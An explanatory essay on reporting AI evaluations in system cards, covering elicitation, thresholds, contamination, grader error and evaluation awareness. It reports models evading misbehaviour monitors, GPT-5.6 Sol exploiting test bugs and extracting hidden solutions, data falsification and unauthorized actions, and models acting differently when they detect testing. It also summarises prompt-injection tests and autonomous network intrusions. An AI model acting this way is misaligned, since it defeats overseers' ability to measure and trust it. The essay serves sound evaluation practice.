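Anthropic's biology assessment of Mythos 5.2 has a different gap. Its evidence is closer to real work than a written test, but it doesn't specify what result would count as a warning. Teams used the model on demanding research scenarios, one of which involved viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants in that scenario, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done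 with Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its higher biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but he could not tell what higher number would have changed the answer. An author can avoid this problem by having the testing team write down what would count as a warning before it sees any results.

For each new model, Anthropic updates its argument about misalignment by reporting which numbered claims from earlier assessments still hold. For Mythos 5.2, it found that growing capabilities had weakened two of the main claims, but that its conclusions still held because they had more support than they needed. Mowshowitz likes the format, which suits frequent releases, but worries that a company could dismiss one small change after another until the original argument no longer holds. Restating the whole argument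 occasionally, as Anthropic can do in its risk reports, would reduce that danger.

### Remaining risk, the decision and the gaps

OpenAI is more open about the remaining risk in monitoring. It reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at evading the systems that watch for misbehaviour. It released the model anyway, mainly because Astra respected restrictions more often in alignment tests. Readers can follow this reasoning and dispute it, since a model that can hide misbehaviour from a monitor might also be able to hide it in an alignment test. OpenAI adds that it will not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment. It doesn't give the limit, so outsiders won't be able to tell when a future model has passed it.

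A card should also give the exact wording of the standard behind each decision. Anthropic judged that using Mythos 5.2 internally does not double the pace of its AI research, and that the model therefore stays below one of the company's thresholds. Mowshowitz disagreed. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of 1.88 (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28), although this estimate was for a later internal model. He reports that, a day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expects from future models. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers observed or expected acceleration, but someone who read only the card would have thought that Anthropic had not met the threshold.

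A card should list the gaps in its testing in one place near the front, with a reason for each: no time, no good method, or no reason to expect a different result. This is the easiest item to write, but perhaps also the one readers are most likely to overlook if the gaps are scattered over many pages, as they are in the Astra card. For example, the UK AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra through long tasks. OpenAI had also noticed agents belonging to the same user communicating with each other in Codex, its coding tool, but none of the measurements in the card cover this.

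### What to withhold and how to mark it

Some details would help an attacker more than any honest reader. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra spent 29 hours finding unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combining them into a working attack, then another 12 hours adapting it to the official release. OpenAI left out the browser's name, the exact configuration and the mechanics of the attack because some systems may not have a fix yet. It also withheld three scenarios that it uses to analyse biological attacks, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker, but showed them to selected outsiders for feedback. In both cases readers learn what kind of material is missing and why, and for the biological scenarios they also learn that somebody outside the company has seen them.

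A card should describe some weaknesses in less detail than others. The gap in misalignment monitoring that OpenAI disclosed for one of Astra's interfaces matters to customers and is of little use to a criminal. A similar gap in the classifiers that look for bioweapons requests would be very useful to a criminal, so the author should describe it in general terms and give the details to a regulator or outside auditor.

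Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding information, and they rarely justify leaving out a test result. A company can protect its training methods and still publish a cutoff date. It may also have promised confidentiality to others. OpenAI does not name the four private companies that tried to break Astra's safeguards. Anthropic reported an unnamed security firm's finding that every other frontier model the firm tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found. Readers can't check an unnamed tester's record, so they should give its results less weight.

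Whatever the reason for an omission, the author should mark it where the material would have been. OpenAI stated what it withheld about GPT-4's training, but the training section of the Astra card leaves out similar information without comment. A good note could be short: "We have left out the names of two products because their makers have not fixed the flaws. The UK AI Security Institute has seen them. We will add them by 1 March." This note gives the type of material, the reason for leaving it out, who has checked it and when it will appear. California's rule on describing redactions applies only to the documents that its law requires.

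### How the current cards compare

These documents are long. The Astra card is a web page of roughly 40,000 words, including the later appendices. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and the card for version 5.1 has more than 200, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon has only 14 pages, but Google also published a 217-page safety report on Argon. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* explains that its model cards summarize the full results in the safety reports, so the 14-page card should not be compared with Anthropic's 319-page one.

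Each arrangement suits some readers better than others. Google's short card works for a customer who wants the main limitations, but anyone judging the risks also needs the report. OpenAI puts everything in one place and published the opening summary separately as its *Safety Overview*, which is probably all that most journalists will read. Anthropic puts part of its argument in its risk reports, and the 5.1 card links to a redacted one from August 2026. Google handles variants most systematically. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists the small, audio and image versions of its models separately. It gives the date of the latest update for most of them but not the original publication date, so a customer can't tell from the list what was available on the day of release.

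The companies also cover different risks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has sections on malicious use and loss of control, followed by tests of dangerous capability in three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. The three categories that OpenAI assesses under its Preparedness Framework leave out manipulation but include a model's ability to improve AI, which is not one of xAI's three areas. Such differences often come from the companies' own policies, so an author should explain why the card omits a risk that competitors test for. Grok 4.20 also runs in two modes, one of them with a single agent, and readers need to know which mode produced each result.

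The largest difference is between a card that briefly describes tests and one that reports none. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared what seven developers had reported about biological and chemical risks. Anthropic reported more than ten evaluations for Claude 4 Opus, with human and AI scores for comparison. DeepSeek reported none for R1, a model whose weights anyone can download.

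## Reporting how hard testers tried to bring out the model's capabilities

A card can report dozens of tests and still leave readers unsure what the scores mean, because a model can fail a task for several reasons. The task may be beyond it, or the testers may have written a poor prompt, withheld a useful tool or stopped too early. Success is easier to interpret, since it shows that the model can do the task unless it cheated or remembered the answer. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test showed and what the model could do with better elicitation.

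A model's test score may be lower than it would be with better elicitation, and a claim that the model is below a capability threshold holds only if the score plus this gap is still below the threshold. If a model scores 47% on a test with a warning threshold of 60%, its developer needs a reason to believe that better elicitation would add less than 13 points. The gap matters much less for a claim that a model has crossed a threshold, because better elicitation would only strengthen that claim. Testers can't measure the gap exactly without the better elicitation, but they can try several methods and report how much the score changed.

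Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking, and it prepared its safeguards accordingly. OpenAI could make that judgement without perfect elicitation, but its finding that Astra falls short of Critical in biology depends on it. Readers therefore need to know how much effort went into the biology tests.

### How large the gap can be

In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cites research in which better elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

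Effort makes a similar difference when testers attack a safeguard. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested how well an AI agent resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The testers then developed new attacks on one set of tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, according to tairc's *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*. A card that reported only the 11% figure would have made the agent look far safer than it was.

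Using more computing power during a test can also raise the score. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take human experts around 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. AISI had set a budget of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Performance was still improving when the budget ran out, so the success rate reflects AISI's budget as well as the model's ability.

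Later in 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed that raising such limits also changes how fast the leading models appear to improve. This complicates AISI's earlier estimates, including one from February that the length of the hacking tasks leading models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its previous estimate. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI stated the conditions behind the February figure, which were that models had to succeed 80% of the time and use at most 2.5 million tokens. Readers can therefore tell that the trend might look different with a larger token budget.

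### The settings to state

The card should first identify the exact snapshot of the model that the testers used. AISI received a newer snapshot of Mythos Preview after its first tests. The newer snapshot finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier one, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, chance alone could explain the difference, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%, and six with 31% to 83%. The newer snapshot also finished a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had done, and this is more persuasive evidence that it was more capable. If a developer tests an early snapshot, the card should estimate how the released one differs.

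The system card should also state whether the testers used a helpful-only version or the released one, which safeguards were on, and how many requests the model refused. Removing refusals usually brings out more dangerous capability, but OpenAI's older model o1 scored better on two chemical and biological tests with its safety training than without it. This may be because the training that removes refusals also damages the model a little. When a test supports an important claim, it is safer to run both versions and report both scores.

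Prompts affect scores enough that each score should come with a description of the prompt used. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on how people report AI tests and proposed a short form that lists each score with its metric and prompting method. They filled it in for OLMo 2, a small open model, which scored 61.3 on one test of general knowledge with no worked examples in the prompt and 23.2 on another with 15. For a second model, Qwen3-4B-Base, they could not find the metric behind several scores and marked those fields as not available. Marking missing information this way is useful because it stops readers from assuming that two scores are comparable.

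For longer tasks, the *scaffold* can matter as much as the prompt. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The card should name the scaffold if it is public and describe it otherwise. It should also list the tools, state whether the model could use the internet, and report any human help, including hints and decisions about which approach to take. If an expert steers the model away from dead ends, the score reflects the expert's skill as well as the model's.

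When testers fine-tune a model for a test, the card should describe the data they used. This matters most for models with downloadable weights, since anyone can train them further after release.

A system card should report the token budget alongside reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Reasoning effort is easy to misreport, and Anthropic has had to correct a card that did so. In AISI's tests of separate hacking skills, Mythos Preview had 2.5 million tokens for the apprentice-level tasks and solved about 85% of them. It had 50 million for the harder practitioner-level tasks and solved about 93%. Without the budgets, a reader might conclude that the model is better at harder tasks. A card should also give the cost in money, because token prices differ between models and an attacker would have to pay them.

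Finally, the card should report how long people worked on elicitation and whether scores were still rising when they stopped. Results with two or three different amounts of computing are enough to show this. If scores had levelled off, more computing alone would probably not have changed the result, although a better prompt or scaffold still could. The reason for a failure can be just as informative. Mythos Preview at first failed AISI's attack on an industrial system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network and never reached the industrial equipment, so the failure was not evidence that it couldn't attack that equipment.

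### Repeated attempts

Repeated attempts can make a rare success likely. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 5% chance per attempt, this is about 40% in 10 attempts and 92% in 50. Two cards could therefore report 5% and 92% for the same model on the same test because they allowed different numbers of attempts.

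The formula fails when the attempts aren't independent, often because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 10% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 5%, but extra attempts help much less.

| Attempts per task | Tasks with at least one success, if every task has a 5% chance | The same, if half have a 10% chance and half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
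| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% |

A broken tool has a similar effect, since it can spoil all 50 attempts. Later attempts can also go better if the model keeps notes on what went wrong in earlier ones. In the real world, the first few failures might alert a security team and end the attack. So a developer should run all 50 attempts, or at least report the success rate for each task separately, rather than calculate the result for 50 attempts from the result for one.

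How the testers chose the best attempt also matters. In a hacking test, the attacker knows immediately whether the break-in worked, so counting the best of many attempts is realistic. But if testers use an answer key to pick the best of 50 plans for a laboratory experiment, they measure what someone who can already recognize a good plan could achieve. A novice would have to try the plans one by one.

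*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, an outside tester, reports that Astra's average success rate on one set of attack scenarios was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of 22 smaller challenges, Astra solved 20 at least once. These figures don't show that the smaller challenges were much easier, because the number of challenges solved at least once grows with the number of attempts and the average success rate does not.

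Repeated failure is weaker evidence that a model can't do a task than it seems. A model that fails ten independent attempts in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). tairc argues in *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* that a failed attack on safeguards likewise shows only that the testers didn't find the behaviour they were looking for.

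Best results are the right measure for many kinds of misuse, since an attacker may need only one success, but a customer who wants to rely on a model needs to know how often it fails. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both best results and failure rates by giving 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related ones.

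The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. They scored 100% when one success in four attempts at a group was enough, but averaged 85.8% when all four had to be right, with the weakest of the five at 80.5%. Across all 18 models, the difference between the two group scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The drop for the best models needs no special explanation, because a model that is right 97% of the time and makes errors at random would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time.

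A card should therefore report the average, the best result and the share of tasks on which the model succeeded every time. The last figure is also needed to assess some dangers, because a beginner who depends on a model for every step of a long laboratory project would be hindered by its unreliability, just as an honest customer would.

### What STREAM and AISI ask for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out the most detailed standard for reporting all this in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and wrote 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Each criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a stricter version worth a full point. Seven of the criteria directly concern elicitation.

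| Criterion | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the score | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | The scores that would count either way, with reasons, and whether the testers set them beforehand |
| Model version | Versions tested, how they relate to the released one, and whether they had full or reduced safeguards | An estimate of the difference in capability, if nobody tested the released version |
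| Safeguards during the test | Which ones were on, and whether testers tried to get around them | How hard the testers tried, or why they didn't |
| Elicitation methods | Prompts, sampling, tools, scaffold and any fine-tuning | How the testers designed the prompts, fine-tuning data, limits on time or tokens, sampling settings |
| Performance | Suitable summary figures, such as the mean and maximum | Readable figures and a reason for choosing them |
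| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs as well |
| Other test conditions | Results with, for example, different tools or safeguards, or a statement that there are none | Summary figures for each condition, or the reason for having none |

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the last criterion with an invented model that averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with a better scaffold. With the better scaffold, a larger budget and the best of five attempts, it reaches 63.7%. Reporting all three results shows readers that only the last would exceed a warning line of 60%. But the last setup adds two changes at once, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from the larger budget and how much from picking the best attempt. Authors who copy this format should add a row with the larger budget alone.

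STREAM's criteria for comparisons with people also cover how the testers brought out the *human* performance. This matters because a warning line is often based on experts' scores. If the experts were tired, badly paid or short of time, the line is too low, and a model can cross it without being as capable as an expert at their best.

The standard grades only how a test is reported, so a developer that made a weak attempt at elicitation but described it fully would get full marks. Its elicitation criteria also don't require the developer to state whether scores were still rising when testing stopped, which is often the best clue to how far the results understate the model's capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the first version for chemical and biological question sets, but they expect it to be fairly simple to extend to fields such as cybersecurity.

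AISI's protocol is a checklist for the experiment itself, the stage before reporting. AISI's specialists in evaluation methods spent two months standardizing it across the institute's teams. Testers first establish a baseline, decide what kind of analysis they will do and run a small pilot. They must also prevent leaks between the tasks they use to develop a method and the tasks they use to measure it. Otherwise they might tune a prompt to the test and mistake the result for a general improvement.

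In the next stage, which AISI calls craftsmanship, testers look for glaring failures, such as a model that can't use its tools properly, and fix them. Then they work through the prompting techniques that could help. They record what failed as well as what worked, in a consistent format, so that colleagues don't repeat experiments. A system card could report these results in a sentence or two. For example, "We tried four scaffolds and the best added three points" gives readers some reason to think that a fifth wouldn't add far more.

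AISI also uses elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and money for computing. This helps because the strongest elicitation may be far beyond the person in the threat scenario. A novice with a laptop, for example, won't build a system of cooperating agents. It is best to report two results, one with the resources of the attacker in question and one with the testers' best effort. The second also gives an early indication of what weaker attackers may be able to do once somebody publishes a better scaffold.

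### AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) is a good example of disclosure. It describes how three OpenAI models attacked Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Unlike in earlier simulations, AISI planted no weakness for the models to find, and experts reviewed the security of the design.

Each model started on a computer with standard hacking tools but no login details for the company's systems. Its goal was to take over the research department's Windows systems by recovering the scrambled password of the main administrator account. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it could finish, and an unrelated technical fault cut the twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

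AISI reported the test conditions in enough detail for a reader to judge whether each one might have raised or lowered the result. The following comes mainly from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Condition | What AISI disclosed | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Off | Better than the public version would do |
| Starting position | A setup error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside | Better than from outside the network |
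| Defenders | Automatic protection, but nobody watching or responding | Probably better than against an alert company |
| Windows security | One group of protections off for technical reasons; no patches from September 2026 or later | Possibly better than on a current system |
| Network | Small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear: fewer ways in, but less to search |
| Human help | None | Worse than with an expert steering |
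| Scaffold and budget | Could be better | Worse than with more effort |

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". They are a floor for the network as AISI ran it, but not for breaking into a company from outside, because the setup error may have let the models skip the hardest part. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the difference between breaking into a network and starting inside it is easy to miss. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately next time. Because it disclosed the error, readers can narrow the claim themselves in the meantime.

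AISI also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Many system cards would have listed the model as incapable. AISI leaves open how much of the difference between Sol and the Astra models is due to time and token limits.

A card should report the time and cost of a typical run as well as the best one. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. For GPT-6 Astra, the median was 42.6 hours and $429. The headline of Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* used the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, though the article also gave the median. The fastest run may be the relevant one for an attacker who can start many runs at once and use whichever finishes first. But a developer that published only that run would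 make its model look about three times as fast as it usually is.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence, but if the attempts are independent, the true success rate could still be as low as about 78% at 95% confidence. It was also important for AISI to mention the twelfth, unfinished attempt by GPT-6 Astra, because testers who can silently drop every run with a technical fault could easily drop some failures too.

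### A completed elicitation table

The table below is for an invented model, Heron 3, and an invented test with 40 hacking tasks. Before testing, the developer decided that the model would need stronger safeguards if it solved 20 or more of the tasks at least once.

| Setting | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Heron 3 of 2 November. We released the snapshot of 20 November, which solved one more task in a repeat of ten tasks. |
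| Version and refusals | Helpful-only version; no refusals |
| Safeguards | All classifiers off |
| Prompt | The goal and a list of tools. We chose the best of six drafts on ten separate practice tasks. |
| Scaffold and tools | A public agent scaffold with a command line and Python; no internet |
| Reasoning effort | High, the highest setting we sell |
| Budget per attempt | 20 million tokens or 12 hours, whichever ran out first |
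| Cost | $31 per attempt on average, $12,400 in total |
| Attempts | 10 per task, with no memory between them |
| Choice of best attempt | The test checks automatically whether the attack worked |
| Fine-tuning | None for this test |
| Human help | None, except that staff restarted seven runs after a server fault |
| Time spent on elicitation | Two engineers for three weeks |
| Average success | 32% (95% confidence interval 20% to 44%) |
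| Best and consistent results | 18 tasks solved at least once, 5 solved every time |
| Results by budget | 12 tasks at 5 million tokens, 15 at 10 million, 18 at 20 million |
| Conclusion | We cannot rule out that the model reaches the line, and we apply the stronger safeguards. |

Without this table, the developer might truthfully have written that Heron 3 solved 32% of the tasks on average and stayed below its warning line. But the model gained three tasks each time the budget doubled. If that continued, 40 million tokens would bring it to 21 tasks, one above the line. The released snapshot may also be slightly stronger than the tested one. The developer could also have settled the question by running all 400 attempts again with twice the budget, which would cost perhaps $25,000.

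The entries are short because most are numbers the testers needed anyway to run the test. Settings that apply to many tests, such as the snapshot and the scaffold, can go in one table, with a separate row only for a test that used different settings.

### Objections to publishing these details

Developers have good reason to withhold some details of successful elicitation, because criminals could use them. Examples include a prompt that reliably gets around a safeguard, the data for training a model out of its refusals, and a specialized tool for writing exploits. McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave such material out of the public report and show it to an independent body, such as AISI, which then confirms in the report what it has seen. STREAM does not deduct points for omissions handled this way.

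Disclosing most settings carries much less risk. A criminal gains little from learning that a test allowed ten attempts or that testers used the highest reasoning effort. The cost per run is harder to judge, since an attacker could learn from it that an attempt is worth the money. But defenders would learn the same thing, and they have more to gain from a public warning because they are less likely to have tried such an attack themselves. After AISI published its results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

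A developer can reasonably withhold a scaffold's code as a trade secret, since it may have taken months to write, but trade secrecy is a poor reason not to report that the scaffold exists, what tools it includes and how many points it added. The developer can also describe the kind and quantity of fine-tuning data without releasing the data, and disclose the token budget, from which a competitor would learn little. A developer that considers even the general method too valuable to describe can ask an outside tester to confirm that the elicitation was thorough, though readers then have to trust the tester.

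A developer can normally publish the snapshot and version, the state of the safeguards, the reasoning effort, the budget and the results at different budgets, the number of attempts and how it chose the best one, the amount of human help, and the time spent. It should describe prompts, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning data in general terms, and publish them in full when they are harmless and not proprietary.

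The objection about the burden on developers is stronger, but it applies more to running tests than to reporting them. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. They also provide a three-page template, which they hope will save developers time. Dhar and colleagues suggest that software could draft the entries from existing technical documents for the author to check. Safety teams often work under intense time pressure before a release, so it would help if the testing software automatically recorded the settings for each test as it ran.

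More attempts and larger budgets take money and time. At the median price, twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $5,000, which is trivial for a large developer. Time is harder to find, because a median run took almost two days and an outside tester with only three days of access, like Apollo Research before Astra's release, could barely finish one round. AISI has released a tool called optstop that continues a test where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable. This saves computing, but the card should then include the stopping rule, because testers who stop whenever they like the result will bias it.

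Developers can also concentrate their effort on the few tests that support a claim of safety. Customers don't need a budget curve for a translation test. But when a developer uses a test to place a model below a threshold and has no time to try a second budget, they should at least write, "We tested one budget and don't know whether a larger one would raise the score."

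## Reporting how far the test results can be trusted

Test results can mislead even when testers elicit a model well and report every setting. For example, the model may have seen the questions in training, or it may recognize that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Card writers usually know about such problems before readers do, and should mention each one beside the results it affects.

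### Saturated tests

A test is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user tries to override the developer's instructions. Astra resisted 99.99% of the time, so even a much safer successor would get almost the same score. The highest achievable score can also be well below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. OpenAI believes that HealthBench, its general health test, is approaching such a limit. The company recommends a version for clinicians' work instead, because improvements on that version better predict improvements on OpenAI's other health tests.

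OpenAI also suspects saturation in two of the four tests behind Astra's High rating in biology. This is puzzling for one of them, because Astra scored only 63.46% on it even with refusals counted as correct. The card would be clearer if OpenAI had estimated the highest score a perfect model could get.

When a developer retires a test, readers may suspect that the new model did badly on it. OpenAI dealt with this well for two of its older tests for the Critical level in biology. It reported Astra's results on them one last time, next to the tests that replace them, and explained the limitations it had found. A card should name every test the developer has dropped since the previous card, with the reason and the last scores.

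### Contamination

A test is *contaminated* if the model saw the questions, or very similar ones, during training, so that the score partly measures memory. The best protection is to use unpublished material. OpenAI wrote its 60 questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge with the company Gryphon Scientific and has never published them. Another test asks a model to predict how mutations change SHP2, a well-studied human protein. OpenAI used unpublished measurements of 411 mutations, gave the model about half of them and asked it to predict the rest, from which it had excluded the well-studied mutations.

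Safety tests have a similar problem, because a developer can train a model on situations much like the ones in the test. The model may then behave well only in those situations. OpenAI built two of its alignment tests after Astra had finished training. A third test tempts the model to cheat on a hacking exercise by attacking other systems. OpenAI said it had not designed any training to target this test but had penalized cheating in other tasks. For each important test, a card should state when the developer wrote it, whether the questions are public and whether training included similar tasks.

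Outside testers also worry that if they run a confidential test on a company's servers, the company could use the questions to improve its next model. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and others. They are testing a small Gemini model in a cryptographically protected environment that keeps the questions out of later training. Until such methods are common, a card can at least state who has had access to the questions.

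### Comparisons with older models

Most readers judge a score by comparing it with the previous model's, so the choice of comparison matters. Mowshowitz found that Google compared Gemini 4 Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always had the better result. The clearest case was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them. A developer can avoid suspicion of choosing favorable comparisons by using the same older model throughout and explaining any exception. For instance, Apollo Research compared Astra with GPT-5.5 instead of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol because it had no access to Sol's written reasoning, and the card gives this reason.

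Test conditions can also affect how two models compare. OpenAI tested how often its models did something unintended in simulated workplaces, such as making a purchase without permission. Without instructions about when to ask for approval, the rate was 18.8% for Sol and 3.4% for Astra, a more than fivefold improvement. With those instructions, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. OpenAI published both pairs. Readers can learn more about the models from the first pair, but the second is closer to what a customer would experience.

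An older model's score can change. OpenAI notes that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it first released. Ideally, a developer would rerun the older model on the current test and state which version it used.

### Small samples

Readers need counts as well as percentages to judge whether a difference between models is meaningful. Apollo tested whether models would falsify data in a simulated research task. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. With only 100 runs, Sol's true rate could be anywhere between about 27% and 46%, but the difference between the models is so large that this uncertainty hardly matters. In one of OpenAI's tests of how well monitors detect what a model has done, the difference between Astra and Sol came mostly from two cases that the monitor had missed. OpenAI looked at those cases and concluded that the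 difference was not meaningful.

A test with no failures is especially easy to overrate. If a model never fails in *n* independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. That is 3% after 100 runs and 0.03% after 10,000. At ten million tasks a day, a model with a 0.03% failure rate would still fail about 3,000 times daily.

More runs don't help if they all repeat a few situations. Astra never cheated in the test that tempts it to, but OpenAI cautions that the test has only two planted targets and is limited evidence about other tasks. A card should therefore report the number of distinct scenarios next to the number of runs. The range of difficulty also matters. METR measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails too often. Only 5 of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so its estimates for the best models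 are unstable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

### Models as graders

Nobody can read tens of thousands of long answers before a release, so developers have other models grade them. Automatic grading can favour the wrong things. On HealthBench, a longer answer has more chances to satisfy the scoring criteria, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. GPT-5.5 leads Astra 58.4 to 56.9 before the adjustment but trails 56.5 to 58.3 after it. OpenAI rightly publishes both sets of scores, along with the average answer length and the size of the penalty.

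Graders also make mistakes, which matter most when the behaviour they look for is rare. If a model lies in one run out of 1,000 and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the honest runs, it will raise about ten false alarms for every real lie. To estimate how often the grader is wrong, people should read a random sample of the runs it flagged and another of the runs it passed. The card should give both error rates and name the grader, because a grader from the same family as the tested model may miss the same problems that the model does.

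Sometimes a test result is hard to trust because it depends heavily on the scoring rule. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. Its estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours under one way of treating these attempts and more than 270 hours under another. METR didn't consider any of the figures reliable. A card should report such a range rather than only one end of it.

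### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model then changes its behaviour, the test no longer shows how it would act in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of Apollo and OpenAI, wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that this awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests.

Experimental evidence suggests that awareness of being tested can make a model look better than it is. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo studied covert actions such as lying and secretly breaking rules. These actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from a model's written reasoning and rarer when they added such remarks, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*.

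Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. In a study published on 3 November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test called Respecting Warnings and in similar cases from real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. How the models interpreted the test seemed to matter most. They respected the warning 61.3% of the time when they correctly interpreted the test as being about respecting it, but only 22.8% of the time when they interpreted it as being about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The researchers caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately and that six models are a small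 sample.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better scores on the test still tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore useful for ranking the models, even though it got their absolute rates wrong. A card can state whether a result supports only a comparison or also an estimate of how often something will happen.

Testers usually measure test awareness by having another model read the tested model's written reasoning and count the runs in which it mentions a test. The share of these runs varies greatly with the setting.

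| Setting | Model | Runs that mention a test |
|---|---|---|
| Real coding work inside OpenAI | Several models | 0.76% |
| Simulation of that work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulation of that work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
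| Respecting Warnings, real use | Six OpenAI models | 4.6% to 23.5% |
| Respecting Warnings, test | Six OpenAI models | 57.0% to 83.7% |

These counts miss cases where a model recognizes a test but doesn't write that it has. They also depend on counting rules. Some testing tools rewind the conversation and try again when the model remarks on the test, so a card should state whether its rate includes the abandoned attempts.

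OpenAI's card for Astra goes further than a simple count by distinguishing *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, from *oversight gaming*, in which the model also appears to act on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. OpenAI concedes that it infers this from the model's written reasoning and cannot establish what caused the behaviour.

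OpenAI also checked whether awareness of being tested explained Astra's better behaviour in the simulation of coding work. Across all tasks, Astra had 53% fewer serious violations than Sol. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model mentioned a test, the difference was about 57%. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to come from runs in which the models mentioned a test, though the check can't rule out an effect of awareness that they didn't mention. Any developer that already counts these mentions can repeat the check with little extra work.

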